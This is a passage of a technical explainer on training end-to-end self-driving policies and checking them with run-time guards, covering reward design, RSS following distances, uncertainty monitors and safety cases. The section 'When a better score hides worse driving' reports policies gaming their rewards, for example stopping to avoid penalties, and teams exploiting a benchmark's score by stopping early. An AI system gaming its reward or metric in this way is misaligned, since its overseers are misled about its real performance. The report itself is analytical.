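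Clean completions on the changed routes of Fail2Drive rose from 55% to 66%. The gain was largest in scenes that call for different behaviour, such as a fully blocked road. In those scenes, the harmonic mean of driving score and clean completion rate (an average that stays low if either is low) doubled from 31 to 62. The same mean fell from 87 to 81 in scenes that test robustness to irrelevant or passable changes, apparently because the policy had become too cautious around untidy roadworks and ran out of time. The policy still completed only 20% of the routes with a wall across the road.

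#### Which parts mattered

Zhong and colleagues removed one part at a time and retrained, with these results on Bench2Drive.

| Version | Driving score | Clean routes |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.3 | 73.5% |
| Without shifted paths and extra speeds | 88.7 | 68.9% |
| Without takeovers near the point of no return | 88.7 | 69.9% |
| Without matching the expert's view | 89.0 | 69.9% |
| Only data from after takeovers | 88.1 | 68.0% |
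| PDM-Lite as expert, ordinary takeovers | 87.9 | 66.7% |
| Policy before this training | 86.6 | 66.4% |

Each part seems to help, but the results of the first three omissions differ by only about two routes out of 220, which is too little to rank those parts. The table gives one figure per version, with no range over repeated training runs.

The clearest result is in the last two rows, where ordinary takeovers by the standard expert raised the score by just over a point and barely changed the share of clean routes. Gao and colleagues gained nearly 4 percentage points with the same expert, but their takeovers came before a predicted collision, while these came after an infraction or when the car was stuck. This suggests timing is an important difference, although the two projects also mixed old and new data differently.

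#### Limits

The rollouts assume that other road users don't react. A driver who sees a car swerve towards her may brake, which would make a rejected plan safe, or swerve the same way, which would make an accepted plan fail. The search also covers only sideways shifts and a few speeds. Zhong and colleagues therefore warn against treating the estimated point of no return as a physical limit. Better labels also don't let the policy see beyond its camera's view. In one failed run, it changed lanes around roadworks and hit a car approaching from behind on the left, where the camera couldn't see.

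### How the three methods compare

| Method | Data collected | Driving score, before and after | Clean routes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TakeAD | about 33,000 samples, five rounds | 61.8 → 71.4 | 25.4% → 40.8% |
| TakeVLA | about 150,000 samples, three rounds | 84.8 → 89.7 | 64.8% → 73.7% |
| RoG-DAgger | about 51,000 samples, one round | 86.6 → 90.3 | 66.4% → 73.5% |

TakeAD's larger gain is weak evidence for its method, because its policy had far more to correct at the start. TakeVLA and RoG-DAgger both started from versions of SimLingo and scored about the same on Bench2Drive. RoG-DAgger used a third as much new data as TakeVLA and no reward-based stage, which suggests that checked plans are more useful per sample than general warnings. Only RoG-DAgger has results on Longest6 v2 and Fail2Drive, so nobody knows whether TakeVLA's gains hold on longer and unfamiliar routes.

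All three depend on a simulator in which crashes do no harm and a program has access to everyone's position. A carmaker with a fleet can record real takeovers, but these provide human driving only after the person takes the wheel. In the RoG-DAgger comparison, leaving out the labelled seconds before the takeover meant that the policy succeeded on about 12 fewer of the 220 routes, which was most of the full method's gain. To label those seconds from real recordings, engineers would have to estimate the positions and speeds of everyone nearby and predict how they would have responded to a plan the car never carried out. Zhong and colleagues propose trying this next in simulators rebuilt from real recordings, such as AlpaSim.

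## Adding rewards to imitation

DAgger and its successors correct a policy by showing it what an expert would have done. Reinforcement learning instead scores the results of the policy's own actions and trains the policy to increase that score, called the reward. Unlike an imitation loss, a reward can reflect whether a deviation from the expert's path is harmless or injures someone.

An imitation loss penalises straying towards a cyclist and straying the same distance towards an empty verge equally, and *DriveDPO* (2025) points out the same problem with braking. Suppose a human driver stops one metre behind a queue of cars. A plan that stops 1.5 metres earlier is safe, and one that stops 1.5 metres later hits the last car, but both have a squared error of 2.25 at the stopping point.

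*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) sorts methods for refining a policy trained by imitation according to the signal the policy receives. In distillation, a stronger driver provides actions to copy, as in DAgger. Preference methods provide pairs of actions, one better than the other, as TakeAD does in part. Reinforcement learning provides a reward. Test-time refinement leaves the policy unchanged and chooses among the plans the policy proposes.

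### An objective with two terms

In a study by Waymo and Google, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy π to maximise

E[Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t)] + λ · E[log π(a | s)]

The first term is the total reward the policy can expect when it drives in a simulator. Here s_t is the traffic situation at step t, a_t is the policy's action, and R is the reward. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The second term, for imitation, is the average log-probability the policy assigns to the human's action in recorded driving. The constant λ sets the weight of this term.

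In ordinary traffic, the policy learns from both the imitation term and the reward. If the car ends up half off the road, the recordings contain no examples to imitate, so the policy learns mainly from the reward.

The reward can therefore be simple. Let d be the gap in metres to the nearest vehicle and e the distance in metres from the car to the road edge, negative while the car is on the road. Then

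R = min(d − 1, 0) + clip(−1 − e, −2, 0)

where "clip" keeps the second part between −2 and 0. In the queue example, the plan that stops early loses nothing for its gap, while the one that hits the car ahead loses 1 point for every step in contact. The reward contains nothing about comfort, lane discipline or traffic lights. Lu and colleagues relied on the imitation term for those.

They set the discount factor γ to 0.92. If the policy acts at the recordings' sampling rate of 15 times a second, a penalty two seconds away has about 8% of the weight of an immediate one (0.92³⁰ ≈ 0.08). The policy would then mainly learn from the reward how to escape danger that is already close.

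### Waymo's test in difficult scenes

The training data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. To find the difficult ones, Lu and colleagues trained a separate network to predict whether Waymo's planner would collide or nearly collide with something if it drove the segment in simulation. They trained policies on the hardest 10% and counted a failure whenever the simulated car hit something or left the road.

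| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

Closed-loop imitation lets the policy drive in the simulator and trains it to make its whole drives resemble human ones. Adding the reward helped most in the hardest scenes, where human examples were scarce. In those scenes, the combined method had 38% fewer failures than closed-loop imitation and 55% fewer than behaviour cloning. Over all scenes, closed-loop imitation had slightly fewer failures than the combined method, though the difference is within the variation between training runs.

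Training only on the hardest 1% of segments also hurt the combined method less than it hurt behaviour cloning. With this training, behaviour cloning failed in 7.66% of the hardest test scenes and the combined method in 3.61%.

These policies received the positions of vehicles, lanes and traffic lights instead of camera images, so they were not end-to-end. Their failure rates are far too high for a real car. A rate of 2.81% per ten seconds is about one failure every six minutes, although some failures happened because the simulated traffic replayed its recorded movements and could not avoid the car.

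### RAD: practising in rebuilt streets

*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies rewards to a policy that drives from camera images. The researchers, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, selected recordings of risky, dense traffic and rebuilt the street in each one with Gaussian splatting. The policy could then drive through the rebuilt street and receive new images after every action.

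In training, the network first learns to detect lanes and road users, then imitates human drivers, and finally alternates between reward-based updates in the rebuilt streets and imitation updates on real recordings. The imitation stage comes before the rewards because reinforcement learning is unstable when the policy starts with no driving ability.

RAD penalises four events: hitting a moving road user, hitting a fixed object, straying too far from the human's path, and pointing too far from the human's heading. Any of them ends the run, since the images usually become noisy afterwards. The penalty for hitting a moving road user affects only the choice of speed, and the other three affect only the steering. This makes it easier to work out which action caused a penalty, but it also means that the penalty for hitting another car teaches the policy to brake rather than steer around it. A large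 swerve that prevents a collision can still be penalised for leaving the human's path.

RAD had about a third of the collision rate of policies trained by imitation when tested in simulated reconstructions of streets it had not trained on. The test used the same kind of simulator as the training, so it does not show whether the gain would carry over to real traffic.

### DriveMLP: a reward for staying near the human

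Someone has to choose the rules and weights in most driving rewards, and people disagree about how much design that involves. The subtitle of *CaRL* (2025) is *Learning Scalable Planning Policies with Simple Rewards*, yet Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, cite it as an example of heavily engineered ones. Their own reward, developed mainly at Mercedes-Benz, comes from the human's recorded path:

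r = α₃ · exp(−α₁ · δ / (κ + ε)) + (1 − α₃) · exp(−α₂ · |v − v*|)

Here δ is the distance between the car and the human's position at the same moment, κ is how far the human moved in the last step, and v and v* are the two speeds. The α values are adjustable weights, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by κ allows larger errors at higher speeds. With α₁ = 1 and ten steps a second, a car half a metre off the human's position gets 61% of the full position reward at 10 metres per second and 78% at 20.

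The formula looks like an imitation loss, but it is applied to where the car ends up after the policy's own actions, so training also covers recovery from the policy's errors. Canevaro and colleagues compared this method with other training methods on nuPlan, using the same small network for each. The network received a map and the positions of road users, not images.

| Training method | Score, replayed traffic | Score, reacting traffic |
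|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 53.6 | 32.4 |
| Learned reward (AIRL) | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Cloning plus safety reward | 77.2 | 78.1 |
| DriveMLP's path reward | 90.4 | 86.5 |

When the surrounding traffic could react, DriveMLP also beat Flow Planner, the best previous imitation planner in the comparison, by 3.2 points. Canevaro and colleagues left out planners trained mainly on traffic-rule rewards, so these results don't show which kind of reward is better.

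Another finding bears on causal confusion. Information about the car's own motion lowered the score of an earlier planner trained on recordings by nearly 10 points, but it helped DriveMLP. In closed loop, a policy that merely continues its current motion soon loses reward, so speed becomes a useful input instead of a shortcut.

Like imitation, the path reward doesn't account for how dangerous a deviation from the human's position is. A car that strays half a metre towards a cyclist earns as much as one that strays half a metre away from her, unless it touches her, which ends the run with a penalty. When the human is waiting at a red light, κ is nearly zero, so a car that stops harmlessly half a metre short earns almost nothing for its position.

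### Learning from paths that fail

A policy can also learn from examples of what not to do. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes BeyondDrive, a method that generates candidate paths, keeps the ones that are close to the expert's but unsafe, and adds a loss that pushes the policy's predictions away from those paths.

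They develop this idea in their own method, NegWAM. For each training scene, a program searches about 16,000 possible paths for those that average between 0.3 and 1 metre from the human's. It then applies NAVSIM's rules to these paths in replayed traffic and stores the ones that score zero. It found at least one such path for 85.8% of the training samples, so in most scenes a plan could average less than a metre from the human's and still fail.

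The added loss for each failing path is

max(0.9a − d, 0)

where a is the distance between the failing path and the human's, and d is the distance between the failing path and the policy's plan. If a is 0.8 metres, a plan half a metre from the failing path has a loss of 0.22. The human's own path has no loss, because there d equals a. The two aims therefore don't conflict at the human's path, and the policy keeps its original imitation loss as well.

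NegWAM scored 40.4 on NAVSIM's hard scenes, 4.1% more than the best comparable method in the paper. On ordinary scenes, it scored 93.3, compared with 92.9 for the best comparable method. These gains are small, and Yang and colleagues list another post-trained policy that scored 52.0 on the hard scenes.

The failing paths come from a fixed list because the policy's own plans are too alike. In one check, eight plans for the same scene differed by an average of only 2 centimetres. Many reward-training methods sample a group of plans and reinforce those that score above the group's average, so they have nothing to reinforce when the plans are nearly identical. Yang and colleagues report that developers therefore make policies propose distinct manoeuvres, or train them on failures and recoveries.

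*RefineDrive* (2026) starts from the policy's own faulty plans. For each one, a program looks up a similar but safe path in a collection of human driving, and the network learns to diagnose the error and produce the safe path. The network then goes through a round of reward training.

### When a better score hides worse driving

A policy learns to maximize the reward as written, which may differ from what its designers wanted. Waymo's reward is never above zero, so a car that stops in a clear spot earns the maximum. The policy trained on that reward alone covered only 71% of the distance the human driver covered. CARLA's old driving score had a similar flaw, which teams exploited by stopping early.

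Lu and colleagues added a reward for progress. A small reward made the car drive considerably further without much loss of safety, but a large one made its overall performance worse. The imitation term also helped the car make progress, since human drivers rarely stop for no reason, but the combined policy still covered 12% less distance than the humans.

Rewards with several parts can hide this kind of exchange. Yang and colleagues warn that a policy may raise its combined score by exploiting an easy part, and that developers usually set the weights by hand. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why the parts matter. Its method leaves a trained driving policy unchanged, adds a network that proposes corrections to the policy's plans, and uses a second network to choose the plan with the highest predicted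 long-term reward.

They tested it in HUGSIM, a simulator of reconstructed streets. For a policy called LTF, the overall score rose from 46.7 to 60.0 and route completion rose from 65% to 93%, while the collision score fell slightly, from 71.3 to 70.8. Driving further with almost the same collision score is useful, but a reader who saw only the overall score might assume the car had become better at avoiding collisions. The collision score did improve for the other two policies they tested, in one case from 56.9 to 76.4.

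AD-MLP, the network without cameras, had the best collision score in the same comparison, 80.2, but completed only 13% of its route. Developers who train with rewards therefore need to check collisions, progress and rule-breaking separately, and to test on at least one measure that is not part of the reward.

### Simulated traffic as a teacher

What a policy learns from reward training also depends on how the other road users in the simulator behave. If simulated drivers always brake for a car that cuts in, cutting in saves time and brings no penalty, so a policy can learn to do it. On a real motorway, some drivers won't brake. In replayed traffic, other vehicles never brake for the policy, so it learns not to cut in.

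On nuPlan, the cloned network lost 21 points when the traffic reacted to it, and DriveMLP lost about 4. These scores show how much a policy can depend on the traffic it trained with, but they don't prove that policies use deliberate-looking tricks such as forcing other cars to brake. Canevaro and colleagues suspect that policies trained on recordings use the positions of other cars as clues to what the human did, and that these clues fail once the other cars respond to the policy.

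Lu and colleagues recommend training with traffic that reacts to the policy's car, but this would undermine DriveMLP's reward. If the policy slows down and the car behind changes lanes, the path the human took in the original traffic may no longer be a good one to follow. DriveMLP therefore trains only with replayed traffic and ends a run when the car strays far from the human's path.

RAD also ends such runs, and Lin and colleagues discard them, partly because rebuilt images become unreliable away from the recorded route. This stops the policy from learning from false images or impossible traffic, but the policy gets no practice in recovering from a large error. Tests on real vehicles could reveal what the simulators miss. Yang and colleagues found few such tests, and their vehicles, scenarios and measures differed too much to compare the results.

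### Cars that other drivers can't predict

A policy trained to maximize a reward may avoid collisions in ways that no human would. Waymo's reward-only policy swerved more and accelerated more abruptly than the recorded drivers. In one simulated scene, it slowed in the middle of a junction and the car behind ran into it. A real driver might have braked in time, but would have had no reason to expect the car to slow there.

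The imitation term brought the policy's steering and acceleration close to the human pattern again, and the combined policy drove through the junction in that scene without a collision. But the imitation term did not remove the problem. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined policy and 40 of closed-loop imitation. In 15 of the combined policy's failures and 6 of the imitating policy's, the car had departed from the recorded human's driving before another vehicle hit it. If these samples represent the hardest 1% of scenes, such collisions happened in about 1.0% of the combined policy's runs and 0.6% of the imitating policy's, even though the combined policy failed less often overall.

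Replayed traffic exaggerates these numbers, and nobody can tell from them how many of the collisions a real driver would have avoided. But they do show that a lower total can include more collisions of one kind. Increasing λ keeps the car closer to human driving but also preserves more of the drivers' bad habits, and Lu and colleagues had to choose the balance by trial and error.

### What imitation still contributes

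A policy trained first by imitation is already a competent driver when reward training begins. Imitation also teaches behaviour that is hard to write into a reward, such as crossing a junction at the speed people expect. When Waymo trained a car with a simple safety reward and no imitation, it drove a shorter distance than a car trained by closed-loop imitation and failed more than twice as often in ordinary scenes.

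However, human recordings may not be the only source of that behaviour. *DriveZero* (2026) trains a camera policy by imitation, but the expert it copies is a policy trained by reinforcement learning rather than a person. The larger version scored 46.6 in HUGSIM, while the best policy trained on human paths in the same comparison scored 38.1. HUGSIM can't measure whether people would find such a car easy to predict, because no person drives the other cars in it.

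## Checking the learned plan while the car drives

Better training makes a policy's mistakes rarer, but engineers still can't prove that its next plan is safe. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* notes that most public research in the field offers better test results rather than formal guarantees. Without changing the network, developers can check each plan before the car carries it out.

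The mechanism that does this is a run-time guard. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the simplest version:

u = u_nom if u_nom is in U_adm, and u_safe otherwise

Here u_nom is the command the planner proposes, U_adm is the set of commands that pass the guard's checks, and u_safe is the fallback, which in this case keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

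Other guards alter the plan instead of rejecting it. In *Enhance Planning with Physics-informed Safety Controller for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a controller takes the network's path and computes steering and acceleration that keep the car close to it. Nearby obstacles add a penalty, which is larger for pedestrians and cyclists, so the controller can leave the path to avoid them.

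### A guard from input to fallback

*Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete guard for end-to-end policies and tests it in the CARLA simulator. The guard receives the policy's planned path, the car's position and speed, and an overhead map of the surroundings that a separate network builds from the camera images.

The guard uses simple equations of motion to predict where each road user will be over the next three seconds. It draws a box around each one and enlarges the vehicles' boxes at later times, when the prediction is less certain. If the car's box is predicted to overlap another, and the predicted collision is not moving further into the future from one check to the next, the guard records a hazard. It also checks for missed stop signals and stuck cars.

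Because a single check may be wrong, the guard is set to take over only when about four of the last five checks have found a hazard. A rule-based driver then plans a way around fixed obstacles and sets the speed to suit whichever road user or stop line requires the most caution. The policy gets control back after 20 checks in a row without a hazard.

Wang and colleagues tried several settings on ten routes, with UniAD as the policy. They counted a takeover as necessary if it came within three seconds before a violation. This measure is rough because a successful takeover may prevent the violation and so not be counted as necessary.

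| Hazards needed for a takeover | Takeovers that were necessary | Violations with a takeover beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 67% | 100% |
| 8 of 10 | 60% | 50% |

Over all 240 test routes and three policies, about 64% of takeovers were necessary, and the guard missed about 6% of violations.

On Bench2Drive, the guard raised UniAD's share of clean routes from 14% to 40% and cut its collisions from 10.7 to 4.9 per kilometre. With the simulator's true positions instead of the camera-based map, the figures were 52% and 3.9. The fallback may do worse on a real car, because its speed formula uses a braking rate of 20 metres per second squared, nearly three times the realistic rate on a dry road.

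A guard also has to finish its check in time. Each check took about 365 milliseconds with camera images but only 4 when the guard received true positions, so nearly all of that time went on perception. Four camera-based checks in a row would take about 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour would travel 20 metres. The pedestrian in the earlier example stepped out only 16 metres ahead. Wang and colleagues point out that their guard runs alongside the policy and is faster than UniAD, which needs about 535 milliseconds per plan, but that doesn't make it fast enough to protect the pedestrian.

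### The safe following distance

The best-known rules for such a guard are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed them at Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology to carmakers, and described them in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. A car boxed in on a motorway can't prevent every collision, so RSS aims only to ensure that the car never causes one. It formalises five common-sense rules, the first of which is not to hit anyone from behind.

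For two cars driving in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

Here v is the rear car's speed and w is the lead car's. The response time ρ is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the lead car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

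Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it responds and another 55.1 while braking from 21 metres per second. The lead car needs 25 metres to stop. The safe gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which is about two seconds of driving at the initial speed.

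Once the gap has been below d for the response time, the rear car must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the one in front, as long as the lead car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. The guard can apply the rule to each nearby car separately and enforce the strictest limit.

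The distance depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change from the example | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| Lead car brakes at 4 at most | 15 m |
| Lead car brakes at 6 at most | 32 m |
| Lead car brakes at 10 at most | 45 m |
| Lead car stops instantly | 65 m |
| Own car brakes at 6 | 22 m |
| Own car brakes at 3 | 59 m |
| Response takes 1 second | 57 m |

A car has no way to determine how hard the one in front can brake, so the guard uses an assumed value. If that value is 8 m/s² and the lead car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car may be following 5 metres too closely, and will hit the lead car at about 23 kilometres per hour unless it brakes harder than 4 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that assuming every car might stop instantly would not allow a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values, which could differ for wet or icy roads.

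The formula also depends on perception for the gap, the lead car's speed, and whether that car is in the same lane. If perception estimates the lead car's speed at 20 metres per second when it is 18, the calculated safe gap is nearly 5 metres too short. If perception misses the car altogether, the system calculates no safe gap for it.

The same problem arises with the pedestrian behind the van, whom the guard can't detect until she steps out. RSS has a rule that cars should be careful where visibility is limited. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared can stop within 16 metres only if it is travelling at no more than about 43 kilometres per hour. The guard would have to enforce that speed beside every such van, whether or not anyone was behind it.

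### DriveSafer

A guard can also choose among several plans. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) builds on the diffusion planner DiffusionDrive. It takes the planner's highest-ranked path and makes variations with slightly different headings and speeds or sideways shifts of less than a metre. It then adds the second- and third-ranked paths, scores all the alternatives against a map and the predicted positions of other road users, and outputs the safest.

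NAVSIM gives a plan a score of zero if it hits a moving road user, leaves the drivable area or clearly departs from the intended direction. DiffusionDrive scored zero in 653 of 12,146 scenes. DriveSafer scored zero in 340, which is 48% fewer but still about one in every 36 scenes.

Most of the gain came from keeping the car on the road. The number of plans that left the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, while the score for avoiding collisions rose only from 98.2 to 98.3. This is probably because the map gives the guard reliable information about the road edge, whereas the guard's forecasts of other road users come from the same network as the plan. The map helps only if the car's estimated position is accurate to within a fraction of a lane.

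The 48% also includes the effect of training. Sural and Rajkumar added training losses for leaving the road, coming too close to others and moving abruptly, and they report only the combined result. Since NAVSIM is open-loop, the result doesn't show what happens after the car follows a corrected path.

### When the fallback causes trouble

A car that brakes whenever its guard finds a problem may avoid a collision but then fail to start moving again. *AutoAgent0* (2026), by researchers at four US universities, measured this in simulation on Fail2Drive's familiar and changed routes. The researchers added guards to SparseDriveV2, a camera-based policy, without retraining it. The policy completed 63.8% of 160 routes cleanly without a guard, but only 55.6% with one that braked when the RSS distance was too short. Its average driving score still rose from 66.7 to 69.5. These figures come from one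 run per route, and the researchers used their own version of the RSS guard.

Their own system adds a separate detector, a rule-based check and a set of recovery manoeuvres, such as reversing or steering around an obstacle. A vision-language model picks the manoeuvre, which must pass the rule-based check before the car moves. The results below show the effect of adding one part at a time.

| Guard | Clean routes | Collisions per route |
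|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Rule-based check | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| Better detection added | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Recovery manoeuvres added | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| True positions instead of detection | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The rule-based check removed nearly four-fifths of the collisions, but the policy completed fewer routes. Recovery manoeuvres for getting past obstacles let it complete many more, but led to nearly three times as many collisions as the cautious fallback. The model also takes seconds to choose a manoeuvre, which is too slow for an emergency.

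On a real road, an unnecessary stop can cause a collision as well as a delay. Suppose a false alarm makes a guard brake a car at 7 metres per second squared from 20 metres per second. The driver behind is travelling at the same speed, 20 metres back, and takes 1.5 seconds to react. Even if she then brakes at 7 metres per second squared too, she hits the car at a closing speed of about 38 kilometres per hour. If the guard had braked at 4 metres per second squared and she had still braked at 7, she would have stopped in time.

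Gentler braking is therefore a better response to a doubtful alarm, but it would be too weak if a pedestrian were really there. A car that stays where it stopped is also a hazard, and stops in live traffic lanes have already led to deaths on public roads.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

RSS checks whether a plan is dangerous given what the car has detected. Other monitors look for signs that the policy is operating in conditions it wasn't trained on, where its plans and detections may both be unreliable.

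*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) lists several kinds of monitor. One uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary driving rebuilds familiar scenes well, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar one. Other monitors look for unusual values inside the policy or for inconsistencies between successive plans. The paper's own method checks whether a vision-language-action model's path matches the manoeuvre the model has just described. A mismatch reveals a fault, but the check misses a dangerous manoeuvre if the model carries it out as described.

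*AutoAgent0* tested a monitor that slows the car when the policy's scores for its candidate plans are too evenly spread or the best plan's lead is too small. With this monitor, SparseDriveV2's share of clean routes fell from 75% to 60% on familiar routes and from 52.5% to 32.5% on changed ones. The monitor did more harm on the unfamiliar routes, where it should have been more useful. These figures measure its effect on simulated driving and don't show how often it recognised unfamiliar scenes, or how often it would on real roads.

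A small difference between the scores of competing plans does not reliably indicate danger. In the earlier example of a box in the road, a good policy may score passing on the left and passing on the right equally because both are safe. But a policy that relies on traffic cones may score a wrong plan far above the others at roadworks without cones.

Even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms, because dangerous scenes are rare. Suppose a detector recognises 95% of the scenes that need caution and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 0.03% of scenes need caution, the upper limit given earlier for Waymo's rare scenes, only about one alarm in 36 is real. If the car brakes hard at every alarm, the detector may cause more danger than it prevents. Wang and colleagues also consider such detectors often impractical because a car has limited computing power.

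### Separate checks or learned caution

Companies disagree about how much of a car's safety should depend on hand-written checks. Mobileye argues that a network trained only on recordings may learn common mistakes, such as rolling through stop signs, instead of correct but rare behaviour. It wants separate systems to check one another. Agarwal (2026), director of onboard autonomy at General Motors (GM), describes a similar position in *Compound AI*. He thinks guardrails make a purely end-to-end network safer but don't let engineers inspect it or test its parts. GM's design therefore also produces readable outputs, such as a map and the tracks of other road users. Waymo also keeps hand-written rules alongside its trained network.

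Wayve's engineers believe that this kind of programming makes a car less safe in unusual situations, because nobody can write rules for all of them. Vijay Badrinarayanan, the company's vice-president of AI, told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in hard-to-predict scenes, whereas human drivers stay safe by becoming more cautious when unsure, Claims Journal reports. Wayve still uses checks, and its system produces a safety map of the traffic and identifies safe paths. All these companies sell or plan to sell what they recommend. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, would not call either approach safer.

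The case for separate checks is strongest for the rules themselves. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified parts of RSS, including the distances for cars driving in the same and opposite directions. Nobody can currently formally verify a whole end-to-end policy. Mobileye assesses perception separately from driving decisions, and can test its detectors on recordings because whether a pedestrian is in an image doesn't depend on what the car does next. But the recordings need to include the views the car will have after its own mistakes.

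The proofs guarantee safety only when perception is correct. In Zhou and colleagues' design, one network produces both the path and the obstacle map that the controller uses to correct the path. If the network doesn't detect a pedestrian, it may plan a path through her, and the controller won't steer around her because she isn't on the map. GM's guardrails can use the same perception outputs as its planner, so they risk the same failure. A developer can't count a guard that shares the planner's perception as independent protection in a safety argument.

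Mobileye's design uses three separate systems. A primary system proposes a path, a guardian checks it, and a fallback system supplies another if the guardian rejects the first. Mobileye states in its presentation slides that if each system fails with a probability of at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combined error is on the order of ε². If each fails once in 1,000 decisions, two or more fail together about three times in a million. But if a tenth of each system's failures have a shared cause, such as heavy snow, all three fail together about 100 times in a million.

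It therefore matters more that the checks are independent than how many there are. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two completely separate self-driving systems, and the company keeps its camera-based perception separate from its lidar. However, braking whenever any one of three sensors signals a danger triples the chance of unnecessary braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*.

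*AutoAgent0* provides some evidence that a guard helps more when its perception is separate from the planner's. When SparseDriveV2 was driving, the guard supplemented its cameras with lidar and a detector from another policy, BridgeDrive, and the share of clean routes rose by 20 percentage points. The gain was only about 5 points when BridgeDrive was driving, where the planner and the guard's main detector came from the same network. Shared blind spots explain at most part of this difference, because BridgeDrive was also the better driver and had fewer mistakes to correct.

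Wayve's objection is right about some rules but not others. A guard that never let the car cross a solid line would leave it stuck behind a broken-down lorry. But the distance a car needs to stop doesn't depend on how unusual the obstacle is. Learned driving can also be brittle in unusual scenes, and a distance check could have stopped the policies that drove into Fail2Drive's wall if another sensor had detected the wall.

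The caution Badrinarayanan describes also requires the car to detect when it can't predict what comes next. SparseDriveV2's uncertainty monitor failed at this, though Wayve may have a better method. Until a developer can show that its system slows down in unfamiliar scenes where it should, there is a good case for a guard with a few physical rules, its own sensors and a fallback that brakes no harder than the danger requires.

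## Building a safety case for a learned driver

After training and testing a policy and adding a guard, a developer still has to convince others that the car is safe enough for public roads. The usual tool is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Railways and nuclear plants used safety cases long before carmakers did.

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "within its operational design domain, the car gives way to pedestrians at crossings". The developer splits this claim into smaller ones, argues that they are enough to establish it, and must support each with evidence such as test results, proofs or crash records. A critic can then object to a particular step, for example by accepting that the car stopped at 5,000 simulated crossings but denying that the simulated pedestrians step out the way real ones do.

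### One requirement in two designs

A car approaching a crossing at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 31 metres to stop if it responds in half a second and brakes at a comfortable 4 metres per second squared. The engineers of a modular system could divide the requirement to give way among its modules. The limits in this example are invented, and a real car would need much stricter ones.

| Module | Requirement | Test | Failures allowed |
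|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Detect a person at the kerb from at least 35 metres | Compare detections with labelled images | 1 in 10,000 |
| Prediction | Recognise that she may cross | Compare forecasts with what recorded pedestrians did | 10 in 10,000 |
| Planning | Plan a stop before the crossing | Supply made-up scenes, or prove that the plan always stops | 1 in 10,000 |
| Control | Stop the car where the plan ends | Measure braking on a track | 1 in 10,000 |

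If every module stays within its limit, the car fails to give way at most 13 times in 10,000, and the engineers know that prediction needs the most work. This total holds only if the tests match what each module receives on the road. A planner that passed its tests on tidy, made-up scenes may fail when perception loses track of the pedestrian for a few frames. Perception and prediction are also usually neural networks, so even a modular safety case depends partly on statistics about learned components.

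In an end-to-end policy, one network replaces the separate perception, prediction and planning modules. Its developers can still require the car to give way to pedestrians at crossings, but they can't assign part of that requirement, such as detecting a pedestrian from 35 metres, to a single component. They can only run the whole policy at many crossings and count how often it gives way. If it fails once in 1,000 runs, they can't easily tell whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian, predicted that she would wait, or learned from drivers who didn't stop. Developers usually respond by adding data and retraining, which may change how the car behaves everywhere else.

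Designs such as UniAD and Waymo's are in between, because engineers can test their object detection separately.

### What the four standards require

The safety standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken camera cable or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily people could avoid that harm. A failure to brake for pedestrians in city traffic gets the strictest rating, D, if fewer than about 90% of drivers could prevent the injury. If more than 99% could, the rating drops to B. A supervised system can therefore get a lower rating than the same policy driving alone, which is justified only if drivers intervene that reliably.

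The standard recommends stricter development methods for higher ratings. Engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and measure how much of the code their tests have run. This works poorly for a neural network, which performs nearly the same multiplications and additions for every image. A test with one picture of an empty road could run almost all of the network's code but would provide no evidence that it had learned to stop for pedestrians.

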